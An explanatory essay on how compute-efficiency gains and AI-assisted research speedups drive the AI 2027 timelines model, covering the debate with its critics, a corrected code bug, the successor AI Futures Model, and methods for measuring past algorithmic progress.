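# Compute-efficiency gains in AI timeline models: extrapolated from data or assumed

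## The assumption and the objection to it

A timeline model is a quantitative forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. The forecaster picks a milestone, then estimates how much progress is needed to reach it and how fast that progress is coming. Forecasts of this kind go back to the 1980s. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the number of operations per second that the human brain performs. In 1988 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and gave a median date of 2050.

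Cotra also accounted for developers learning to do more with the same hardware, by converting improvements in algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra computation. Later models, including Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, added a step in which AI systems take over part of AI research, which makes the forecast date earlier. Forecasts of very capable AI within a few years rely on both steps, and critics dispute how far any data support them.

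### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Developers raise it by buying more chips and running them for longer. They also find methods or better data that achieve the same performance with fewer operations. The efficiency gain is the factor by which the required training compute falls. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains accumulated since some reference year.

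METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives a minimal example of effective compute in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). Suppose a later model uses twice the training compute of an earlier one, and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance. Effective compute has then risen fourfold. If the earlier model took 10^25 FLOP, the later one took 2 × 10^25, and a developer using the old methods would need 4 × 10^25 to match it.

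Software progress is the broader term and covers all improvement in AI that does not come from using more compute. Efficiency gains are the usual way to measure it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, for instance, uses the term to mean needing less training compute for the same capability because of better algorithms or data.

### What AI 2027 assumed

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional leading AI company through the end of 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the reasoning behind the scenario's dates. It uses two methods to forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task the company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply. The first method extends the trend in time horizon. Time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task, in the time it takes a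 skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The second method, the benchmarks-and-gaps model, starts from the date when AI systems reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. It then adds the months needed to close each remaining gap between those problems and the real job.

Both methods divide AI progress between compute and algorithms. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that each accounted for half of the progress in 2024.

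"Half" needs unpacking, because the two parts multiply. The natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

software share = log(efficiency gain) ÷ [log(efficiency gain) + log(compute growth)]

A share of one half therefore means that the yearly efficiency gain equals the yearly growth in training compute. Peter Johnson, who debated the model with Lifland online in the weeks after its publication, took Epoch AI's figure for compute growth, about 4.6x a year, and inferred an efficiency gain of 4.6x a year. Effective compute would then grow about 21x a year. Over three years, it would grow about 9,500x, compared with about 97x from compute growth alone.

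Johnson inferred the 4.6x figure. Lifland and Jurkovic measure progress in months at the 2024 rate, which doesn't require a growth factor. *Comments on AI 2027* gets a different number from the same model. It describes the model's growth rates after 2028 as half the earlier ones, at 2.35x a year for compute and 1.5x for algorithms. Doubling the algorithm rate gives an earlier efficiency gain closer to 3x a year, which is about 42% of progress by the formula above. The modeller replied that the later rates were "quick guesses".

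The assumption also covers future progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a progress multiplier as how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI achieves what would otherwise take five weeks. In the scenario, the fictional company reaches 1.5 by early 2026, and the multiplier keeps rising after that. Since compute growth does not accelerate in the model, the forecast can curve upward only because of the multiplier or a separate assumption that time horizons lengthen faster than exponentially.

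### Johnson's objection

Johnson first argued that efficiency had not grown at the rate claimed in the forecasts and would not do so in the near future, and he offered a bet on it. He did not deny that periods of fast growth occur, but he objected that nobody had shown gains that stay reliable over as many years as the models cover. He called it "indefensible" to count a few such periods as a long-term trend.

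Another commenter answered by pointing to DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the training compute. Johnson replied that GPT-4 was a poor baseline, because OpenAI had not trained it especially efficiently, and that two models don't establish a trend. The comparison doesn't settle the matter. At 4.6x a year, the compute required should have fallen about fourteenfold over those 21 months, but DeepSeek-V3 used only about six times less than GPT-4, which works out to 2.8x a year. Because DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model, 2.8x understates the gain by some unknown amount.

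Johnson next addressed the model's several speedups. Lifland invited him to argue on the merits against one of them, the assumption that time horizons will double more quickly by the time AI systems saturate RE-Bench. Johnson answered that he could not take the speedups one at a time because they rested on basically the same intuition, that AI strongly enhances AI research "in a virtuous cycle". He could find no mechanism for them other than compute efficiency. If he is right, several inputs that look independent would all be wrong together.

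Johnson is right that the number for this parameter came from intuition, but wrong about the shared intuition. Lifland and Jurkovic give two reasons for a shorter doubling time: long tasks may become easier to master once a system handles medium ones, and a plain extrapolation would overshoot the milestone. Neither reason involves AI-assisted research. A third adjustment, for a starting set of tasks that differs from METR's usual one, only makes the estimate more uncertain. Lifland and Jurkovic write that they "intuitively aggregate" all three adjustments into a range of 0.5 to 18 months.

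Then he turned to the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which he called no trend extrapolation at all but "purely guesses about calendar time", in a form hard to disentangle or validate. Lifland's own median estimates for the gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, allow a rough check:

| Gap | Lifland's median (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 | Required horizon and doubling time |
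| Cost and speed | 6.9 | Past falls in the price of AI |
| Working without external feedback | 6 | Judgment, helped by RE-Bench results |
| Unknown further gaps | 5.5 | Judgment |
| Large codebases | 3 | Rough reading of METR's tasks |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | Judgment |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 | Judgment |

The top two rows make up nearly 60% of the total and draw on measured trends, so "purely" is unfair, but the rest is much as Johnson described it. For work without external feedback, Lifland's 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic's median is 3 months, while the median from outside forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, is 18. Lifland and Jurkovic attach a measurable milestone to each gap, so later events could in principle prove an estimate wrong, but they concede that no existing benchmark can settle the question. The estimates are in months of 2024 progress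 rather than calendar months, and the simulation applies the half share and the multiplier when it converts them into dates.

The sharpest exchange was about why efficiency should count as equal to compute. Lifland objected to Johnson's yardstick because it measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an older model's performance. He wrote that much of software progress consists of getting better performance from the same or a larger compute budget. At the largest budgets this is frontier progress, which a catch-up measure would miss. He granted that such progress is harder to quantify, but wrote that this was "not an excuse for ignoring it".

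Johnson replied that the modellers had justified parity mainly with a set of Epoch AI measurements of catch-up progress. If their actual justification is something else, he argued, then "the estimates are not based on trend-extrapolation and are conjecture". He added that a quantity nobody can measure in the past or falsify in the future does not deserve high credence.

The objection is sound as a point about evidence. A measured catch-up rate can support a forecast at that rate, but anything a modeller adds for frontier progress needs its own support. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (Lifland, May 2025), which credits Johnson with prompting it, gives the evidence for Lifland's estimate. Gains at fixed performance on general tests were mostly 2.5–3.5x a year, which is a software share of 38 to 45% given his figure of 4.5x for compute growth. Gains in mathematics and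 coding were more than 10x. His combined estimate was about 4x, or 48%. He then raised it to 6.3x, or 55%, to allow for methods that help more at larger scale, but no measured trend supports this increase, and he called himself highly uncertain about its size. Parity is a defensible guess because it is a little above the general measurements and well below the coding ones.

The debate changed the model, though not always in the direction Johnson wanted. Lifland's update of 7 May 2025 credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes. Adding uncertainty about the software share moved the median date for the superhuman coder two to three months later, while raising the central share from 50 to 55% moved it one to three months earlier. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research had a larger effect, of 8 to 13 months. The modellers paid $500 each to Johnson and a second critic,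 a pseudonymous physicist known as titotal. Their later *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reported the combined effect of both critics' corrections and a few of the modellers' own. In the time-horizon method, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The modellers did not accept that weak evidence is a reason to hold back a model. They argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. That answers someone who wants no forecast, but Johnson was asking only for a label on the part of the forecast that does not come from data. In December 2025 the modellers partly met this request by adding a disclaimer to both supplements that the forecasts rely "substantially on intuitive judgment" because the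 evidence is too thin to extrapolate conclusively. The disclaimer covers each forecast as a whole and does not separate the inputs that come from data from those that are assumed. The question is still relevant because effective compute remains central to the successor model in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

### Three claims inside one assumption

Sorting the inputs means pulling apart three claims that the phrase "algorithms are half of progress" tends to run together:

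- (a) Efficiency rose at a certain rate in the past.
- (b) That rate will continue alongside compute growth.
- (c) AI will raise it.

Claim (a) is a measurement, so it can be wrong if it rests on too few models, bad estimates of training compute, or a poor test of performance. The hardest problem, which METR points out, is deciding when two models built with different algorithms have "the same performance". Earlier studies mostly compared how well models predict text, which misses improvements developers make after the main training run, such as those behind reasoning models. More and better data would still narrow the disagreement. The dispute between Johnson and his opponents over DeepSeek-V3 was about (a).

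Claim (b) is an extrapolation, so even an exact answer to (a) would not settle it. During the period behind the past rate, training compute was growing several-fold a year and, on Lifland's rough guess, the quality-adjusted number of researchers at the leading companies was growing by 50% a year. Either could slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates over 2019–2025, and that nobody knows whether compute can keep its pace through 2030. Because both trends were steady over the same years, it is hard to infer how one would change without the other. Johnson expected efficiency gains to fall off as compute growth slows. Lifland agreed that there would be some slowdown and said that the model would ideally include it, but thought it too small to change the overall result. The original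 model does halve both compute growth and human-driven progress from about 2028 or 2029, so the modellers never claimed that the trend would continue indefinitely.

Claim (c) is about cause and effect, under conditions that mostly have not occurred yet. Testing it properly would require comparing a company that uses AI in its research with the same company without AI, and we can observe only the first. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster, a multiplier of 1.03 to 1.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume much larger multipliers for systems that did not exist when they wrote: 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for an AI that outdoes the best human researcher, 250 for one far beyond that, and 2,000 for a superintelligence. They reached these numbers by breaking research into steps and judging how much each would speed up, and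 by surveying AI researchers about hypothetical cases. Past efficiency trends, however well measured, include no observation of a multiplier of 5, so someone could accept (a) and (b) and still have no estimate for (c).

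## How efficiency gains enter a timeline model

The AI 2027 timelines model first estimates how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separate current systems from the superhuman coder. It then simulates the calendar day by day, counting how much of that progress each day completes. Efficiency gains enter in the second step, as a rate relative to 2024. This step requires the share of progress that comes from software and a guess at how much AI will speed up software progress.

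### The requirement in months

The time-horizon method starts from 15 minutes, the length of task at which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% success rate in METR's tests. Lifland's median for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs is 10 years of work, while Jurkovic's is a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours a year, getting from 15 minutes to 10 years takes about 16.3 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward. For n doublings, the requirement is then:

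exponential growth: months = 4.5 × n

superexponential growth: months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With Lifland's 16.3 doublings, the formulas give 73 months if the doubling time stays constant and 37 months in the superexponential case. He put 45% probability on each case and the remaining 10% on doublings that get slower. The model adds a median of 4 months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about a month because companies' internal systems are better than the ones they release.

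The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts later, when AI systems average 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly what Lifland and Jurkovic think the best human could score with eight hours per task. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past top scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, and it reaches 1.5 in 2026. The simulation draws the date from each forecaster's own range rather than directly from this curve. Lifland's range runs from September 2025 to the start of 2031. The gaps that follow add up to 42.5 months at his median estimates.

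*Comments on AI 2027* objects to the whole approach, arguing that people have poor intuitions about which abilities a task requires, so new gaps keep turning up once AI closes the old ones. The modeller replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal, though he accepted that people once made this mistake about chess. The model accounts for this problem only by allowing 5.5 months for unknown gaps.

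### From months of progress to calendar time

Both methods pass their requirement to the same loop. For each simulated day, the code works out what fraction f of the requirement is already complete and sets the pace from it:

algorithmic rate = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^f

total rate = (algorithmic rate + compute rate) ÷ 2

Here m₀ is the progress multiplier at the start, about 1.1, and m₁ is the multiplier once the superhuman coder exists. Lifland's median for m₁ is 8.5, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's is 5.5. The interpolation is geometric, so equal steps of progress raise the algorithmic rate by equal factors. Halfway to the milestone, with Lifland's medians, the algorithmic rate is √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. The compute rate is still 1, so the total rate is about 2, and each calendar month brings about two months of progress at the 2024 rate. At the milestone, the total rate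 reaches 4.75.

The division by two is the equal-share assumption. If software has a share s of 2024 progress, the general form is:

total rate = s × algorithmic rate + (1 − s) × compute rate

The rates add because the shares are measured in logarithms.

Suppose AI has made software progress five times as fast as in 2024, while compute still grows at its 2024 pace. If software and compute each account for half of overall progress, overall progress is (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 times as fast as in 2024. If software accounts for only a quarter, it is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 times as fast. If instead AI does not speed up software and compute growth halves, overall progress falls to 0.75 times its 2024 rate with equal shares. It falls further, to 0.625 times, when software accounts for a quarter, because compute then accounts for more of the progress.

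While both rates stay at 1, the total is 1 regardless of the share. Two forecasters who split 2024 progress 50/50 and 25/75 would make identical forecasts for as long as both trends continued, so the results could not show which split was wrong. The share affects the total only when the two rates differ, and its effect is proportional to the difference.

In the AI 2027 model, the share of progress attributed to software affects the forecast because AI speeds up algorithmic progress. The modellers later gave 60 months as roughly the median requirement in the time-horizon method. With the algorithmic rate rising from 1.1 to 8.5, the model completes those 60 months of progress in about 31 calendar months if software and compute contribute equally, and in about 40 if software contributes a quarter. The choice of share therefore shifts the forecast by about nine months, although past trends could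 not have revealed which share was correct.

The built-in slowdown works differently. It halves human-driven progress from about 2028 and compute growth from 2029. An algorithmic rate of 5 falls to 2.5 if AI multiplies what humans do, and to 4.5 if AI's contribution adds to theirs. The code takes the geometric mean, about 3.35. With no help from AI, both rates drop to one half and the share again makes no difference. The loop doesn't include the case Johnson worried about, in which slower compute growth also slows efficiency gains, because the formula for the algorithmic rate doesn't depend on compute.

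### How much the speedups move the forecast

Johnson thought that even engaged readers failed to see how much the AI speedups drove the results. One person arguing with him doubted this and, before checking, wrote down a guess that removing the speedups would move Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from about the start of 2029 to about the start of 2031. That would mean the speedups bring the superhuman coder roughly 1.5 times sooner. When he then ran the code without the speedups, the median was March 2031.

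That confirmed the guess, but two years is a large difference for a forecast less than four years out. In a long critique published in June 2025, Titotal compared the original benchmarks-and-gaps model with and without the speedups and reported a four-year difference in the median. The two runs may have disabled different parts of the model.

Johnson answered with plots of the time-horizon method for the cases without superexponential growth, and called the speedups "extremely determinate of the results". The formulas support his claim for those cases. With Lifland's medians and the cost adjustment, exponential growth requires about 77 months, which the speedups shorten to about 40. Without the speedups, the slowdown also affects the simulation. At the start of 2029 it would still have about 32 months of progress to make, which would take 64 months at half speed.

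He was also right that the superexponential curve hides the effect. The superexponential requirement is only about 41 months, so the speedups can save about 20 months, and the simulation mostly finishes before growth slows. These estimates are close to those the modellers later reported for median parameters, which were January 2027 with the superexponential curve and September 2028 without it.

Lifland and Jurkovic's appendix, which Lifland extended in May 2025, now includes runs with each source of acceleration removed. Lifland interprets them as showing that the superexponential curve matters much more in the time-horizon method than in benchmarks-and-gaps, while the AI speedups are important in both. Johnson had asked for this kind of test. He believed that a forecaster with no prior attachment to the result would have said at the outset that the two accelerating terms determined it.

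### Superexponential growth and the charge of double counting

The progress multiplier sets how quickly effective compute accumulates, while the superexponential curve sets how much effective compute each further doubling of time horizon takes. Time horizons could still follow this curve if AI gave no help with research. Each doubling would then take less time than the last, even with effective compute growing at a constant rate.

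The modellers gave two conceptual arguments for the curve. The first is that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has a time horizon with no upper limit, so if developers can build it with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must eventually outpace any exponential. The second is that long tasks depend mainly on skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another, so going from one year to two should take less extra ability than going from one minute to two. Titotal was sceptical that this applies to language models, because examples and tutorials for year-long projects are much rarer than for short ones.

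He objected more sharply to the particular curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether the simulation starts from 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds, and whatever horizon the superhuman coder needs. The modellers answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the system already is. This is a reasonable defence of the curve at today's starting point, but it also means that the starting horizon and the doubling time are not independent inputs, although the original code let users change one without the other.

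Johnson's charge of double counting concerned the evidence for the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had justified the curve partly by METR's finding that horizons doubled about twice as fast from 2024 onward as they had over the longer period. Johnson pointed out that the model also assumes AI is already speeding up research. If it is, that speedup could explain METR's acceleration by itself, and the acceleration would not be evidence for a separate superexponential term. He added that Epoch AI's data showed software progress holding steady in absolute terms and shrinking as a share of the total. Lifland replied that the two dynamics are clearly separate and that both belong in the model.

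The charge fails in this form on the model's own numbers. A starting multiplier of 1.1 raises the total rate to only 1.05, which would shorten a doubling time of 7 months to about 6.7, far from 3.5. A different overlap is harder to dismiss, because the model uses METR's recent acceleration twice. The acceleration lowers the starting doubling time from 7 months to 4.5, a pace the model extends as a long-term trend, and it also serves as evidence that doublings will get faster still. If the acceleration was a temporary burst in 2024, both inputs would be too optimistic.

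The modellers have since given up most of this argument. In December 2025 they wrote that the recent speedup is not strong evidence for the curve and that they rely on the conceptual arguments. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced their next model, Kokotajlo leaned towards a one-off cause for the speedup, the rapid growth of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from a small base. Progress on other benchmarks also sped up at the same time, including ones on which nobody expects superexponential growth, and companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute.

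They also conceded a smaller case of double counting that Johnson had not raised. The baseline unit is a month of 2024 progress, but the modellers estimated that AI was already speeding up research by 3 to 8% that year. Applying a multiplier of 1.1 to that baseline therefore counts part of AI's contribution twice.

### Running the model backwards

Most of the model's assumptions about AI-assisted research concern the future, but titotal found a way to test them. The loop measures progress in months of 2024 progress and can start from any date, so he ran it with negative time steps to see what it implied for earlier years.

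As the simulation went back in time, the algorithmic rate kept falling and dropped below 1. That would mean AI assistance had slowed research down, which nobody had proposed. By titotal's calculation, the curve implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, well above Jurkovic's guess of 3 to 30% for the help from AI tools. Titotal also calculated that for the same formula to give a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier at the superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17.

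He then used the corrected calendar to plot the time horizons the model implied for past systems. With Jurkovic's median parameters, the superexponential curve fit METR's historical data badly, and the exponential curve fit only loosely. He also showed that the data do little to constrain the choice of curve. A milder accelerating curve with three fitted parameters matched METR's eleven data points about as well as a fitted superexponential one, but it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, by which time the superexponential curve had already reached infinity.

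Lifland and Kokotajlo at first replied that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, and later withdrew that statement. Much of the misfit came from a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the part of the multiplier above 1, on the intuition that going from a 10% speedup to 20% is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The intended formula is:

algorithmic rate = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1) ÷ (m₀ − 1)]^f

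The progress multiplier can never fall below 1. The intended formula and the published code, which had a bug, both start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but halfway through, the intended formula gives 1.87 and the published code gave 3.06. A 60-month requirement takes about 39 calendar months with the intended formula and 31 with the bug. In the modellers' own simulations, the bug shifted the median by about nine months.

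With the bug fixed, the modellers repeated titotal's test. Before looking at the result, they collected six people's estimates of how much past models had sped up research. They set the multiplier at 1 for OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and arrived at 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The corrected curve ran close to these estimates. The formula now matches the modellers' beliefs, but this is weak evidence that the beliefs are right, because nobody had measured the speedup and the estimates came from Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the AI Futures Project.

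The time-horizon test used real data and gave mixed results. The superexponential curve fitted much better than before, while the exponential one became clearly worse at the three earliest points. The modellers attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they had not run the test before publishing. They said they would have caught the bug if they had. They also gave the oldest points less weight because METR had measured them with a different set of very short tasks.

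Titotal's remaining complaints were about structure. He noted that the curve labelled "exponential" is superexponential in calendar time once the loop has run, and the modellers added a qualifier to their text. He also objected that the benchmarks-and-gaps method shortens the doubling time at RE-Bench saturation even in simulations where the doubling time is supposed to be constant. The modellers agreed that this was not ideal but said it made little difference to the results. On RE-Bench, he argued that an unconstrained fit would put the ceiling near current scores, so the milestone would never be reached. The modellers replied that nobody should accept a ceiling of 0.5 when known solutions already score 1.0, but they agreed that the RE-Bench stage served little purpose and dropped it from the next model.

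### Lifland's defence of judgement

The bug was easy to fix. Johnson and titotal disagreed more fundamentally with Lifland about how useful a model like this is when so many of its inputs are guesses.

Lifland asked Johnson which step of his argument he rejected. He argued that forecasting when AGI will arrive is important, and that no forecast can include every factor that matters unless someone estimates several parameters by intuition. Publishing such a forecast, he argued, still improves public understanding and exposes the reasoning to criticism in a way that a vague statement of belief does not. He concluded that it is good to build and publish such models.

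Johnson had "nothing against publishing models like this", but wanted the forecasters to lead with the assumptions that most constrain the result instead of leaving them in appendices. Lifland agreed that more tests and better justification would be ideal, but said they would have taken much longer and would probably have led to a similar conclusion about 2027. Johnson thought this was false for the two accelerating terms, and the later revisions suggest he was at least partly right.

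Titotal held that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or validation behind it. Lifland replied that people can't avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, bears the costs now and gets the benefits over decades. Ignoring AGI as too speculative amounts to assuming that it is far off, while refusing such a commitment because the future is uncertain amounts to assuming that AGI may be near. Titotal advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed in general but asked what that meant in practice, since spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years leads to very different plans from giving some weight to the short timelines of people who work at AI companies.

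This is a good argument for making estimates, but it doesn't establish how much weight they deserve. A commenter on titotal's critique said that extrapolating measured trends is a different kind of evidence from a set of functions that well-informed people have adjusted until the curves match their intuitions. Lifland mostly agreed, but insisted that METR's data and RE-Bench give his model some empirical support. He said he had tried not to tune the parameters to fit what he already believed, but had probably done so to some extent.

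His own forecasting record gives some support for trusting judgement over the model. In April 2025 his favoured method gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he published an overall median of 2030, mainly because he expected unknown errors and omitted factors to cause delay. By December he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

### The AI Futures Model

The biggest change in the successor model, released in December 2025, was to how software progress works. Lifland's May 2025 update had already moved in this direction by combining research labour with compute to get research effort, applying the AI multiplier to that effort, and assuming that every doubling of total effort yields the same progress. In the original loop, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. The modellers later said they had not noticed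 this assumption. With diminishing returns, a permanent doubling of effort speeds up progress at first, but the speedup gradually fades because each new doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the new version follows the same logic in more detail. It still extrapolates METR's time horizons as a function of effective compute, up to a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. What drives the software part of effective compute is now research effort, which depends on three things:

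- coding labour, human and automated
- compute for running experiments
- research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments

Better AI coders speed up experiments, but the supply of experiment compute limits how much that helps. The equal-share assumption is therefore no longer a fixed weight in a formula. Software still accounts for most of the progress towards AGI in most simulations.

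With median parameters and superexponential growth in both models, the date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The modellers traced this difference of nearly five years to four kinds of change. About two years came from a smaller effect of AI assistance before the milestone, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because the new model assigns lower multipliers to intermediate systems. The old bug accounted for only half of the gap in those multipliers. Treating experiment compute as an input to research, projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and revising parameters, mostly for time horizons, each added about a year. A correction in January 2026 moved the new model's date back slightly.

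Roughly three of the five years thus come from how the model treats AI-assisted research, the part Johnson had singled out. The modellers say that these changes in method shifted their views more than new data did. That is to their credit, but it also shows how much the 2027 date had depended on the form of a few equations.

The new treatment also changes what happens after AI takes over research entirely. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress kept accelerating even with a fixed supply of compute. The modellers had roughly derived that ratio from their guess at how long human researchers would need to get from the superhuman coder to the next milestone. The AI Futures Model separates the growing difficulty of finding new ideas from the opposing effect of improvements in AI research taste. If only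 research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last at the median. The doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations are at least as aggressive as the old model. In simulations where the doublings don't get faster, progress can still be sustained by growing compute, which the old takeoff model left out.

The new model still relies on judgement. Its makers now acknowledge in the introduction that only some of the parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Lifland still puts his own forecast for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, later than the model's output of late 2030. His main reasons are possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. The model assumes that training data will improve in step with algorithms.

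The superexponential curve also remains, though slightly less steep. At Lifland's median, each doubling of time horizon now takes 0.92 times as much growth in effective compute as the previous one, up from 0.9. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, replacing the curve with a plain exponential delays the Automated Coder by about five years, to 2034, although the faster doubling time seen since 2024 brings it back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing only the ratio between successive doublings can move the milestone from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that time horizon may be too loosely defined to estimate the ratio precisely, and that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would give a tighter forecast. Kokotajlo had come to a similar view, and would rather extrapolate measured gains in coding speed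 if a good series of measurements existed.

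## How past efficiency gains are measured

Measuring efficiency gains requires the training compute, performance and release date of each model in a set. Published estimates for language models range from about 3x to about 60x a year. They differ partly because data are sparse and partly because they measure different quantities, and most don't measure the quantity a timeline model needs.

Most estimates of past efficiency gains measure catch-up progress, or how quickly later models match an old result with less compute. A timeline model needs frontier progress, the improvement at the largest compute budgets. Measuring that directly would require training a model with old methods and a modern compute budget, which companies have little reason to pay for. The usual workaround is to train a series of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate to the larger budget, as Aaron Scher of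 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

### One test held fixed

The simplest method is to take an old model's score and count how many operations newer models need to match it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) does this for AlexNet, which set a record in image recognition in 2012. By 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year, or a doubling roughly every 16 months.

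This method needs no statistical model, since every training run shows how performance rises with compute. Its weakness is that the target, AlexNet's score, was seven years old by 2019 and far below the best, so the result describes how much the compute needed for an easy task had fallen. Hernandez and Brown also observed that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, which is the idea behind effective compute. They said in advance that a doubling only every five years would count as a slowdown.

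Cotra's biological-anchors report assumed slower progress than this, with compute efficiency doubling about every two and a half years. According to Epoch AI's review of the evidence, one reason was that researchers tune their methods to the tests they report. The review also cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that underestimating software progress may have made her median date more than a decade too late.

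The standard early estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Their data covered models from 2012 to 2023, tested on standard collections of text such as Wikipedia articles and scored by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They fitted a formula in which loss depends on the model's size, the amount of training data and the date, and used it to calculate how much less compute a later model would need for the same loss. They estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3x a year.

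The main difficulty is that compute and methods improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate with a regression. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI review, gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x a year for this result after an update to the data. He also acknowledges that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

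Loss also measures little of what a model gains after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. This matters for AI 2027, which forecasts when an AI will be an excellent programmer, because much of the recent improvement in programming came from later stages of training.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks cover those later stages, but they don't last. A test that separates this year's models is usually too hard for models from three years ago and too easy for models two years from now. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted

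score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that have no test in common. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

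To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability each increase in compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so that differences within a family reflect compute alone. With k known, they calculated b for every model and tracked how it rose over time among the most capable ones. The yearly efficiency gain is then

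efficiency gain = exp(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, this comes to about 6x a year.

Everything depends on k, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough data to estimate it. Each has four models.

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2–10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1–10x) |
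| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7–50x) |

A small k means that compute brought little improvement, so the formula attributes more of the progress to software. Ho and colleagues could not explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1. They were suspicious of the value but had no good reason to drop it.

They also analysed the data in other ways. Estimating k from all models at once, instead of within families, gives 2.7x a year. This is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the effect of better methods. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gives 20x, with an interval of 7x to 40x. Estimates from nearly the same set of models can therefore differ more than sevenfold, depending on a choice of analysis that has no obviously right answer.

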